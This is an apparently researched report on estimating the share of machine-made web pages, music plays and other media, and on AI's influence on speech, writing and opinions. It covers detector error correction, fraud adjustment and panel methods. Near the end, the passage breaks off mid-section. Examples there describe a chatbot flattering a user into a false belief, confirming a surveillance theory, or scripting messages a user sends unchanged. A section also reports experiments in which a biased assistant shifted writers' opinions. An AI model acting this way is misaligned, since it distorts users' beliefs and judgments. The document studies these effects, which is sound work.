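Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of English pages from the July 2026 snapshot and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The first figure is lower because the snapshot includes many older pages that AI could not have written. The second is harder to interpret because, according to the study's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and they are not a random subset. If blogs date their pages more often than shops do,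 for example, blogs will be overrepresented in the 35% figure.

Bestvater and colleagues drew a simple random sample of 10,000 pages from each snapshot. When the detector flags 10% of them, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points either way, which is small compared with the detector's errors. But a simple random sample may contain very few pages of a rare type. Researchers who want to compare types can sample the rare ones more heavily, correct each group for detector errors, and then weight the results.

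Suppose half of the sampled pages come from well-known sites, where 12% are machine-made, and half from obscure sites, where 28% are. The share in the sample is 20%. If well-known sites hold only 10% of all pages, the share for the whole web is

0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 28% ≈ 26%.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of machine-made items that a detector labels correctly, and specificity is the share of human-made items that it labels correctly. The pages it flags include machine-made pages that it catches and human pages that it flags by mistake:

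flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of human-written ones (its specificity), so it wrongly flags the other 5%. If it flags 28% of all pages, the machine-written share is (0.28 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 27%. The two figures are close because the missed pages and the false alarms nearly cancel. If it flags 6%, the share is (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 1%. Out of 1,000 pages, the detector would then flag 60, and people would have written about 49 of those.

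A small mistake about specificity also matters much more when the detector flags few pages:

| Flagged share | Prevalence if specificity is 94% | If it is 95% | If it is 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 26% | 27% | 28% |
| 6% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Researchers therefore need a detector's error rates on the kind of pages they are studying. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written English texts in a standard test set. On English pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, the detector flagged 4.5%. On pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5%. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests the detector was reacting to page templates rather than the writing.

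A test can overstate a detector's sensitivity if the developers trained it on similar texts. Open Pangram caught about 90% of fully AI-generated English text when Visokay and colleagues included a test set related to its training data, and about 73% when they left that set out. Using the higher figure would have made their estimate of prevalence about a fifth too low.

### How detectors go out of date

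A detector's error rates change as companies release new models and people change how they write. Suppose new models lower the example detector's sensitivity from 90% to 60% while prevalence rises from 27% to 40%. The flagged share would fall from 28% to 27%, and a researcher using the old error rates would report that prevalence had fallen to 26%. If people instead picked up AI's turns of phrase and specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the researcher would report a rise to 31% even if prevalence had stayed at 27%.

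Bestvater and colleagues' data suggest that the style of AI text has already shifted. They counted words that AI models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 28 in late 2025, then fell to 26 in early 2026. While the rate fell, the flagged share of .com pages rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. Newer models may use these words less, or writers may have learned to delete them. Either way, a detector built on a word list would have started to miss pages. The same problem affects methods that infer AI's share from word frequencies across a whole collection rather than classifying individual pages.

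Sensitivity also depends on which model wrote the text. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, tested a commercial version of Pangram on articles the agency had generated itself. The detector missed 0.35% of those by GPT-5 and 3.5% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both rates are low, but Graphite published no test of generated articles that a person had edited, which are probably harder to detect.

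Researchers can't use old web pages to measure how a detector's specificity has changed since 2022, and they can't assume that people wrote the newer ones. The best remedy is probably to commission new text each year from people writing under supervision, generate more with the latest models, and retest the detector on both.

### An estimate from five million pages

Visokay and colleagues followed all of these steps in their October 2026 paper. They drew 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, a threshold that 58% of archived pages meet. To compare central and obscure sites, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher when many well-linked sites link to a domain.

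The researchers ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English. The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as a control, since nearly every flag on those pages had to be a mistake. As a check, they ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the control pages, and it flagged only two.

The researchers used a Bayesian model, which treats sensitivity and specificity as uncertain and estimates them together with prevalence, instead of putting a single value for each into the formula. The model generates thousands of combinations of prevalence and error rates that fit the data, and their spread gives the margin of error. Specificity can differ by language, page length, tier and type of domain. The researchers then weighted each group by its number of pages.

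| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The overall share of AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. About four-fifths of the increase since December 2021 came from the two least central tiers, which include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Those tiers hold 70% of pages, so they would have accounted for most of the increase even if the share had grown equally in every tier. But AI text is also more common on them, and the gap remained when the researchers gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

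The 95% interval for the overall share runs from 22.9% to 24.4%, which understates the real uncertainty. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the data alone can't separate the two. The main model lets the detectors' error rates change once after 2021 and then holds them fixed. If the rates never change, the estimate is 27.7%, though that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot where specificity could keep drifting, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the researchers allowed. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that their latest figure depends on the assumption that error rates stayed fixed after the one change.

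The estimate also depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram, because the second, Binoculars, seems to perform poorly on ordinary web pages. In tests, Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of AI text, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram had flagged. If Binoculars caught 34% of AI text on the web and wrongly flagged 3% of human pages, at most about a third of Open Pangram's flags would be right. In the model, Binoculars' poor performance on ordinary web pages accounts for the low overlap instead. This is probably correct, because Open Pangram's flags began to climb only around ChatGPT's release, and false alarms alone would not easily explain that timing.

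The estimate for pages with no English is even less reliable. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI-generated texts in other languages, so the estimate has to count each text it catches as nearly three. Reasonable changes to the model produce estimates from 13% to 18%.

### Why other estimates differ

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published English websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them and ran a commercial version of Pangram on each page's longest paragraph. An old page that the Archive first saved in 2025 would count as new, which may make the figure slightly too low.

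Graphite put the share of new English articles that are "primarily AI-generated" at 50% in early 2026, averaging three detectors. Its earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025), used a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of older articles as AI-generated. The earlier estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average, enough to change the headline from AI creating "as many" articles as humans to creating "more".

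| Source | Population | What counts | Result | Correction for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages in all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% | False alarms and misses |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% | None |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | Generated or substantially edited | 35% | None |
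| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% | None |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI | 50% | None, but averages three detectors |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Generated or mixed | 9% | None |

Much of the spread comes from which texts each study sampled. Graphite kept only articles and lists, which companies often publish to attract visitors from search engines and can now produce very cheaply. Newspapers have reporters and editors, and the larger ones seem to use AI less. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 1.7% of articles at papers with circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. They also found it in 8% of English articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

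Correction would barely change the newspaper figure. An independent test found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts, which would account for only about 140 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles. Russell and colleagues also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. GPTZero agreed on 98.4% of the human articles but only 78.4% of the AI ones. Even if GPTZero were right every time, the share would only drop from 9.1% to

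0.784 × 9.1% + 0.016 × 90.9% ≈ 8.6%.

The gap between Bestvater and colleagues' 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages is much harder to explain. Both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl snapshots from the summer of 2026. Detector errors account for little of the gap. If Open Pangram wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches about 72% of AI ones, correcting for those errors raises the 10% to about 13%. Page length accounts for more. If 58% of pages have enough text to qualify for Visokay and colleagues' larger study, and all the machine-made pages are among them, 13% of all pages is about 22% of the qualifying ones.

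That still leaves a difference of about 11 points. The teams set different thresholds for flagging a page. Visokay and colleagues also extracted each page's main text before running the detector, while Pew used the full body text. Until someone runs the same pages through both procedures, the AI-written share of English pages is uncertain by a factor of two or three. Both studies, however, show rapid growth, with AI text most common on .com sites, less common on .org and rare on .edu and .gov.

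Two detectors can agree on most pages simply because both flag few of them, so high agreement can be less reassuring than it looks. Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram and a commercial Pangram model agreed on 96% of pages, but two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%.

Graphite's share of new articles has also been flat since early 2025, while growth in Visokay and colleagues' share of all pages has nearly doubled. A stock can keep rising when the flow is flat. Suppose 20% of pages in a snapshot are machine-made, and over the next year new pages replace 27% of them. If half of the new pages are machine-made, the share rises to

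0.73 × 20% + 0.27 × 50% ≈ 28%.

That is a rise of 8 points, but the following year's rise would be only 6. A flat flow can therefore explain continued growth but not faster growth. The acceleration might come from old pages rewritten by AI, more human writing being mistaken for AI text, or pages that Graphite didn't count, such as shop listings.

### What a crawl leaves out

Common Crawl misses private messages, text inside apps, most of the major social networks and any site that blocks crawlers, and it probably captures too few pages from sites with paywalls. Detectors are unreliable on very short text, so Visokay and colleagues set a minimum of 500 characters, which also excludes individual posts, comments and reviews. A page with 50 reviews can pass the minimum, but it gets a single label, whether AI wrote five of the reviews or 45.

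These gaps could bias the estimate in either direction. Russell and colleagues found little AI use in large newspapers, many of which have paywalls, so including more of them would lower the estimated share. Including social networks could raise or lower it. Common Crawl also changed its site selection during the period to avoid link spam, so some of the change between snapshots may come from the new selection method rather than from changes in the web itself.

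### Watermarks and disclosure labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone writing without the key will pick words from the favoured half about 50% of the time, so a 200-word passage will have about 100 of them, give or take 7. The chance of such a passage having 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000.

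A watermark's false alarm rate is known in advance and should hardly change as people's writing changes. But checking for watermarks can miss machine-made text, because anyone can run a freely downloadable model without a watermark, and rewriting or translating a passage can remove one. Suppose 6% of pages carry a detectable watermark. If a quarter of machine-made pages carry one, then 24% of all pages are machine-made, and if half do, 12% are. Nobody knows the right fraction, so counting watermarks gives only a minimum. A company that let statisticians use its watermark key could still help them track how far its own models' text had spread.

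Dolezal and colleagues say that text watermarks are easy to circumvent. Many countries have passed laws that rely on watermarks or after-the-fact detection, and the researchers warn that these laws may be inadequate.

Disclosure labels depend on publishers admitting that they used AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged newspaper articles by hand, and only seven disclosed AI use. At that rate, counting labels would have put AI use at about 0.3% of newspaper articles instead of 9%. Of the 200 outlets they examined, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and the rest had none. A new disclosure law could sharply raise the labelled share without any change in how journalists work. Labelled articles could be more useful for testing detectors, because they are real published examples of AI text, though outlets that disclose AI may use it differently from those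 that don't.

Dolezal and colleagues suggest verifying human authorship instead, with cryptographic signatures similar to those in C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a file came from. A signature could show who published a text and which software they used, but it could not easily rule out that the writer had copied the words from a chatbot. Unsigned text would also be impossible to classify until nearly everyone who writes for the web signed their work.

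## Estimating how much of what people consume is machine-made

More than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music are entirely AI-generated, but they account for less than 0.5% of listening. Oliver Schusser, an Apple Music vice-president, gave both figures in April 2026, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. AI's share of deliveries is therefore at least 65 times its share of listening.

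The gap can be this large because a song now costs almost nothing to make, while people have limited time to listen and spend most of it on a few popular songs. A song that nobody hears can't change anyone's taste, so the share consumed is a better measure of cultural influence than the share produced. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI may dominate the supply of culture while people still dominate demand, as long as they have the money. Production figures alone can't test that argument, but they do show what people can choose from, which matters if someone looking for sleep music finds only AI tracks.

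### Counting plays instead of tracks

A consumption-weighted share counts each item in proportion to how much people read, watch or hear it. The formula is the same as for company decisions, Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, but here aᵢ is 1 if item i is machine-made and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the item's plays, views or minutes.

Suppose a music service receives 100,000 new tracks in a month, and AI made 40,000 of them. AI tracks get 1 million of the service's 100 million plays that month. AI therefore accounts for 40% of new tracks but 1% of plays.

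Part of this gap comes from comparing new tracks with plays of the whole catalogue, which includes decades of older songs. If that month's new tracks got 20 million plays, including all the AI plays, then AI's share of new-music plays is 5% and the gap shrinks from a factor of 40 to a factor of 8.

Some plays come from bots that people run to collect royalties. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* describes a man in North Carolina who pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8m with bots and hundreds of thousands of AI songs. Fraudulent plays have to be subtracted from both the AI plays and the total. The table does this with the fraud rates that the French streaming service Deezer reported for 2025, which were up to 85% of AI plays and 8% of all plays.

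| | AI plays | All plays | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1% |
| Fraudulent | 850,000 | 8,000,000 | 11% |
| Genuine | 150,000 | 92,000,000 | 0.16% |

Correcting only the AI plays for fraud would give 0.15%, which is nearly the same. But if half of all plays were fraudulent, leaving the total uncorrected would halve the result.

### Music

Deezer has published the most data. Its software looks for traces that music generators leave in the audio and that people usually can't hear. Writing for the company in October, Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up more than 50% of new tracks on peak days, so the share on an ordinary day is lower than the headlines suggest.

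| Service | AI's share of new tracks | AI's share of plays |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, November 2025 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| Deezer, October 2026 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | Over a third | Below 0.5% |
| Qobuz, September 2026 | No figure | 0.38% |

The 2025 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the figures for Qobuz, a smaller French service, come from TechRadar's *No, AI music isn't taking over the world*.

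Correcting for fraud at the 2025 rates reduces Deezer's 1–3% AI share to roughly 0.2–0.5% of genuine plays. The result could be higher, because Deezer says that up to 85% of its AI plays are fraudulent. Phonandroid's *Cette plateforme française a osé compter les écoutes de musique IA* reports that Qobuz judges 60% of its AI plays fraudulent, which leaves genuine AI plays at about 0.15% of all plays. Apple reports a much lower fraud rate than Deezer, with manipulated streams under 0.5% of the total, according to 9to5Mac. The companies may define or detect fraud differently, so small differences between their fraud-corrected AI shares mean little.

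AI-generated music's share of plays on Deezer has at least doubled since November 2025, but the fraud rates are for 2025, so it is uncertain how much of the increase came from human listeners.

All these figures come from the platforms, and no outside auditor appears to have checked them. Deezer also sells its detector. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) claims that the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If so, errors hardly affect the share of uploads. They could still distort the share of plays, because a single hit can have more plays than thousands of obscure tracks combined. If the detector wrongly flagged one song with 1% of all plays, it would double AI's measured share in the example above. Someone should therefore check the most-played flagged tracks by hand.

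The services' policies also keep the shares low. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Qobuz's *AI Charter* says its contracts forbid suppliers to deliver fully AI-generated music, and the company credits its low figure to playlists that people choose. The results are therefore a poor guide to Spotify, which has 777 million monthly users and over 30% of the global streaming market, according to The Ankler. Spotify appears to have published no comparable figure. In August it began asking creators to label AI songs, as Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) reported, but a count of voluntary labels would give only a minimum.

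The share of people who hear any AI music is much higher than AI's share of listening. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. If each of that 57% had one such track among 1,000, and everyone else had 1,000 human-made tracks, AI's share of the tracks would be about 0.06%. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no AI tracks in their playlists. The summary of TechRadar's *'Every label in the world is delivering AI'* confuses the two measures, giving Apple's figure of 0.5% of usage as 0.5% of users.

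### Video, books, images, advertising and news

Outside music, almost nobody publishes consumption-weighted shares.

| Medium | Latest figure found | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Short video | 21% of the first 500 YouTube Shorts shown to a new account, 2025 | Kapwing, which sells video-editing software |
| Long video | None | |
| Books | 82% of 558 herbal-remedy titles on Amazon, 2025 | Originality.ai, which sells a detector |
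| Images | 15 billion generated by August 2023 | Everypixel, a stock-image company |
| Advertising | About 40% of video ads in 2026, a forecast from 2025 | The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body |
| News | 9% of US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Russell and colleagues, who include staff of the detector company Pangram |

**Video.** Kapwing's 21% comes from what YouTube showed one account with no viewing history. Kapwing also looked at 15,000 of the most popular channels and found 278 that contained only low-quality AI video. Those channels had 63 billion views in total. YouTube said in 2025 that Shorts alone received 200 billion views a day, so the channels' all-time views equaled less than eight hours of Shorts views. Including channels that mix AI and human video would raise the total.

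**Books.** Originality.ai picked a subject that probably attracts many AI-written books, and counted titles rather than copies sold. Amazon has required publishers to declare AI-generated text since 2023 but doesn't show the answers to customers. Amazon could calculate the AI share of books sold by combining those answers with its sales data.

Everypixel's estimate for images is old, and it counts every image that people generated, including those they deleted. Counts of generated music also include discarded work. Chaoszine, citing a November 2025 Billboard article, reports that the generator Suno makes seven million songs a day. Deezer was then receiving about 50,000 AI tracks a day from all generators, or one for every 140 songs that Suno made.

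The IAB's figure for AI's share of ads is based on what advertisers said they expected, and it includes ads that AI only enhanced. An advertiser that tests 500 AI versions of one ad could also raise that share without people seeing any more AI ads. Ad platforms could instead weight each ad by how often people saw it.

**News.** The 9% counts every article equally, but AI use was much rarer at large newspapers (1.7% of articles) than at smaller ones (9.3%). If the large papers had 70% of the readership, the share weighted by readers would be about

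0.7 × 1.7% + 0.3 × 9.3% ≈ 4%.

Websites probably follow a similar pattern, since AI text is less common on the most central ones.

### Views, minutes, money or lasting popularity

Suppose someone spends an evening watching 60 AI-generated clips of ten seconds each and then a 110-minute film. The clips earn two cents in advertising, and the film costs $4 to rent.

| Weight | AI's share of the evening |
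|---|---|
| Views | 98% |
| Minutes | 8% |
| Money | 0.5% |

Minutes are the best general unit because films, songs and articles can all be added together in one total. However, counting minutes overstates the importance of anything that plays in the background, such as rain sounds that run all night.

Weighting consumption by money shows what producers have a reason to make more of. Spotify and Apple Music pay artists in proportion to their share of plays, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), so weighting by money on these services gives nearly the same result as counting the plays that earn royalties. Anadolu's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms* cites a 2024 forecast by CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies, that generative AI could account for about 20% of streaming revenue by 2028. If revenue follows plays, AI's corrected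 share on Deezer would have to grow at least 40-fold to reach 20%.

Lasting popularity is probably the measure closest to cultural influence. A researcher could count only plays at least a year after a song's release, which would exclude brief fashions and most spam. The drawback is that results for songs released in 2026 would not be available until 2027 or later.

However consumption is weighted, sampling plays is more efficient than sampling tracks. If 1% of plays were of machine-made tracks, checking the tracks behind 10,000 randomly chosen plays would estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 tracks could easily miss the few hits that account for much of the listening.

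### When a person writes the song and AI performs it

Music services define AI music differently. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks, while Apple's "Made With AI" label applies when AI created a material part of a song. Two record-industry bodies, the RIAA and IFPI, want separate labels for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

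Detectors can't settle how much of a song is machine-made because they examine only the recording. If someone writes a song and has AI sing and play it, Deezer's software might flag it as fully AI-generated. The software would probably pass a song as human if AI wrote it and a band recorded it.

A workable rule is to count a song as primarily human if people supplied at least two of its words, tune and performance. If it has no words, the source of the tune breaks a tie. Asking for "a sad country song about rain" doesn't count as supplying any of the three, but rewriting most of the AI's lyrics counts as supplying the words. Under this rule, the woman's song is primarily human and the band's is primarily AI. For news, the parts could be the reporting and the wording, with the source of the reporting breaking a tie.

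The rule arbitrarily treats the three parts as equally important, although words, for example, matter more in rap than in dance music. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI in the creative industries, uses a five-point scale of creative control, which preserves more detail than a single cut-off. Both approaches depend on creators reporting honestly how they worked. A Rolling Stone investigation, cited by The Decoder, found that top producers and songwriters were using AI generators but keeping quiet about it.

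Publishing several totals is therefore better. Suppose that of 1,000 plays, 2 are of fully AI-generated songs, 10 are of songs that people wrote and AI performed, and 100 are of songs where AI only helped with production. AI's share is 0.2%, 1.2% or 11.2%, depending on how many of these groups count. Listeners also seem to distinguish between these kinds of song. In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45% thought it acceptable to use AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

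### Answers written for one reader

A chatbot's answer usually has one reader and never appears on a public page, so web crawls and bestseller lists don't include it. Summaries at the top of search results are similar, since a search engine can write a new one for each query.

People read a lot of AI-written text. OpenAI reported that by mid-2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If the average answer is 200 words, that is about 5,000 words per person, or 20 minutes of reading a week. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to those without one, so they may often have read the summary instead of a page that somebody wrote.

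Leaving these answers out can make AI's share of reading look far too small. Suppose someone reads for an hour a day, spending 50 minutes on web pages and 10 on chatbot answers. If AI wrote a tenth of what they read on the web, its share of their web reading is 10%, but its share of all their reading is

(5 + 10) ÷ 60 = 25%.

Chatbot answers have mixed authorship too. If a chatbot summarises a newspaper investigation, a reporter found the facts, but AI chose which ones to include and how to word them.

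### Human work that an algorithm selects

A feed can take over some of people's choices about what to watch and share, even if humans made everything in it. YouTube's chief product officer said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time.

Recommendation by algorithms needs its own measure, because adding it to the machine-made share would hide the difference between an AI-made film and a human-made film that an algorithm recommended. The table divides 100 hypothetical minutes of viewing.

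| | The viewer looked for it | An algorithm offered it |
|---|---|---|
| People made it | 28 | 70 |
| AI made it | 1 | 1 |

The machine-made share is 2%, and the algorithm-selected share is 71%. The 71% figure overstates the loss of choice because recommendations respond to what viewers have watched before, and viewers can skip them. A platform could measure the algorithm's effect by giving randomly chosen users a feed in date order and comparing what they watch with what other users watch.

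### Panels that record what volunteers see

A panel of volunteers could collect data on both chatbot answers and recommendations. They install software that logs the pages they visit or, as in Stanford University's Screenomics research, takes a screenshot of their phones every few seconds. Screenshots capture chatbot conversations and social feeds, and how long each stays on the screen. They often also show whether a video came from a search or a feed.

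Panels are accurate enough to measure large shares but not small ones. If AI's share of reading varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a random panel of 900 people would estimate the average to within about 1.3 points. That is good enough for a share of 25%, but not to distinguish 0.2% of music plays from 0.5%. Platform records are much better for measuring shares that small.

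Volunteers also differ from other people. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage may refuse to join or pause the recording, so a panel would probably underestimate private use. Screenshots capture messages from friends who never agreed to take part, so researchers need to process the images on the phone and keep only totals. Researchers also still need a way to tell whether a person or a machine made each item, which is hard for a short post in a feed, though easy for a chatbot's answer.

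Even with these problems, a panel is the most promising way to count chatbot answers and web pages in one total. AI companies could help by publishing how many words their systems show people each month, which researchers could check the panel's estimates against.

### Bot traffic and the 90% claim

Imperva, a company that sells protection against bots, reported that automated programs generated 51% of web traffic in 2024. Traffic figures count requests for pages, not who wrote or read them, so they don't show that machines have taken over the internet, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of this. If one person and three search-engine bots each request a human-written article, bots account for 75% of the traffic, even though a human wrote everything the person read.

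The claim that AI will soon make 90% of online content is a forecast about production, so even if it came true, AI's share of consumption could be small. It became widely known through a 2022 Europol report, which cited Nina Schick's 2020 book on deepfakes. Schick attributes a narrower forecast to Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video. He thought synthetic video might account for up to 90% of all video within three to five years. The claim therefore seems to have begun as one executive's guess about his own industry, which Europol broadened to all online content.

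## Measuring AI's influence on what people think and say

An unscripted podcast conversation between two people counts as human content under any definition used to count machine-made media. But the speakers may have picked up a phrase from ChatGPT or asked it what to think about the week's news. Measuring AI's share of content misses this influence, which could be large because hundreds of millions of people talk to a handful of AI systems.

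People would welcome some of AI's influence on what they think. If a chatbot explains that antibiotics don't cure colds and a man stops asking his doctor for them, he would probably endorse the change on reflection. If it flatters him into believing that his colleagues are plotting against him, he would reject that belief once he understood how he came to hold it. A useful measure of lost human influence would count only changes that people would reject in this way.

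### Words that spread into speech

"Delve", which AI models tend to overuse, became more common in scientific abstracts soon after ChatGPT's release, but scientists might just have been pasting in ChatGPT's text. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) points out that, more generally, detecting AI text does not show whether human language has changed.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided this problem by studying speech. They later extended the study to April 2026, using 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models edit human texts and compared the results with the originals. For each favoured word, they built a synthetic control from a weighted mix of words that the models neither favour nor avoid.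 The mix had followed the same path as the favoured word before ChatGPT's release, so it estimates how common that word would have been without ChatGPT.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected from its control (95% interval 22% to 63%). Use of the word rose about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, but it fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of them. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in earlier months.

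Some AI-written scripts could have slipped through, since the software that screened for spontaneity was about 90% accurate. If a tenth of the remaining episodes used such scripts, they would have to contain "delve" 5.4 times as often as normal to produce the whole rise:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 1.44.

That is possible for a word ChatGPT used so often, so the podcasts alone don't settle the question. Yakura and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

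The experiment shows that people pick up words from AI, at least for a few minutes. They pick up words from each other about as much, so the main difference is how many people hear the same few AI systems.

Word lists go out of date for speech, as they do for web pages. By the last six months of data, "delve" had fallen 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. This may be partly because speakers avoid a word that now sounds like AI, which would itself be a form of AI influence. Someone tracking only "delve" would conclude that the influence had vanished, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated.

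### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

AI can improve each person's work while making the work as a whole less varied. Suppose writers choose evenly among 20 plots. The chance that two random stories have the same plot is Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of stories that use plot i, which comes to 5%. If half of the writers instead take the same one of those plots from a chatbot, the chance rises to about 29%, even if that plot is better than most.

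Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence story with or without ideas from AI (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, 2024). Readers rated the AI-assisted stories better on average, but stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories by writers with no AI.

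The random assignment shows that access to AI caused the similarity, but not that it changed the writers' own imaginations, since they may only have used what AI gave them. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He) compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with a model trained to follow instructions. Essays written with the instruction-trained model were more alike, mainly because of the text the model contributed. The text people wrote themselves was as varied as before, which is good evidence against a deep influence on the writers' own thinking, at least within a single session.

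Opinions may be easier to shift. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Their essays moved towards the assistant's view, and so did their answers to a survey they took afterwards without its help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people's writing more alike and influenced the views and judgments they expressed.

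Many similarity studies can't measure AI's influence on people. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the studies it reviews compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. One found that each additional college admissions essay by a person added more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. This finding would matter if applicants submitted GPT-4's essays unchanged, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 affects applicants who use it for advice.

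The similarity score can also mislead. Researchers often convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that this score responds to length first. If AI makes everyone's essays longer, their similarity score could change even if their ideas stay the same. Comparing texts of the same length, as Doshi and Hauser did, largely avoids the problem.

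To measure lasting influence, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of writers an AI assistant for several months, then have everyone write without it. They could also vary the number of assistants. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers who have no AI, one general assistant, or two with different roles, since a single assistant may lead everyone to the same ideas.

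### Judgments that people hand to a chatbot

Conversations with chatbots show influence more directly than finished texts do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

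- **Belief:** Claude confirms a user's theory that the government is watching them.
- **Value judgment:** a user relies on Claude to decide whether they are a good person.
- **Action:** Claude scripts a user's messages to a romantic partner, and the user sends them unchanged.

Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level of severity.

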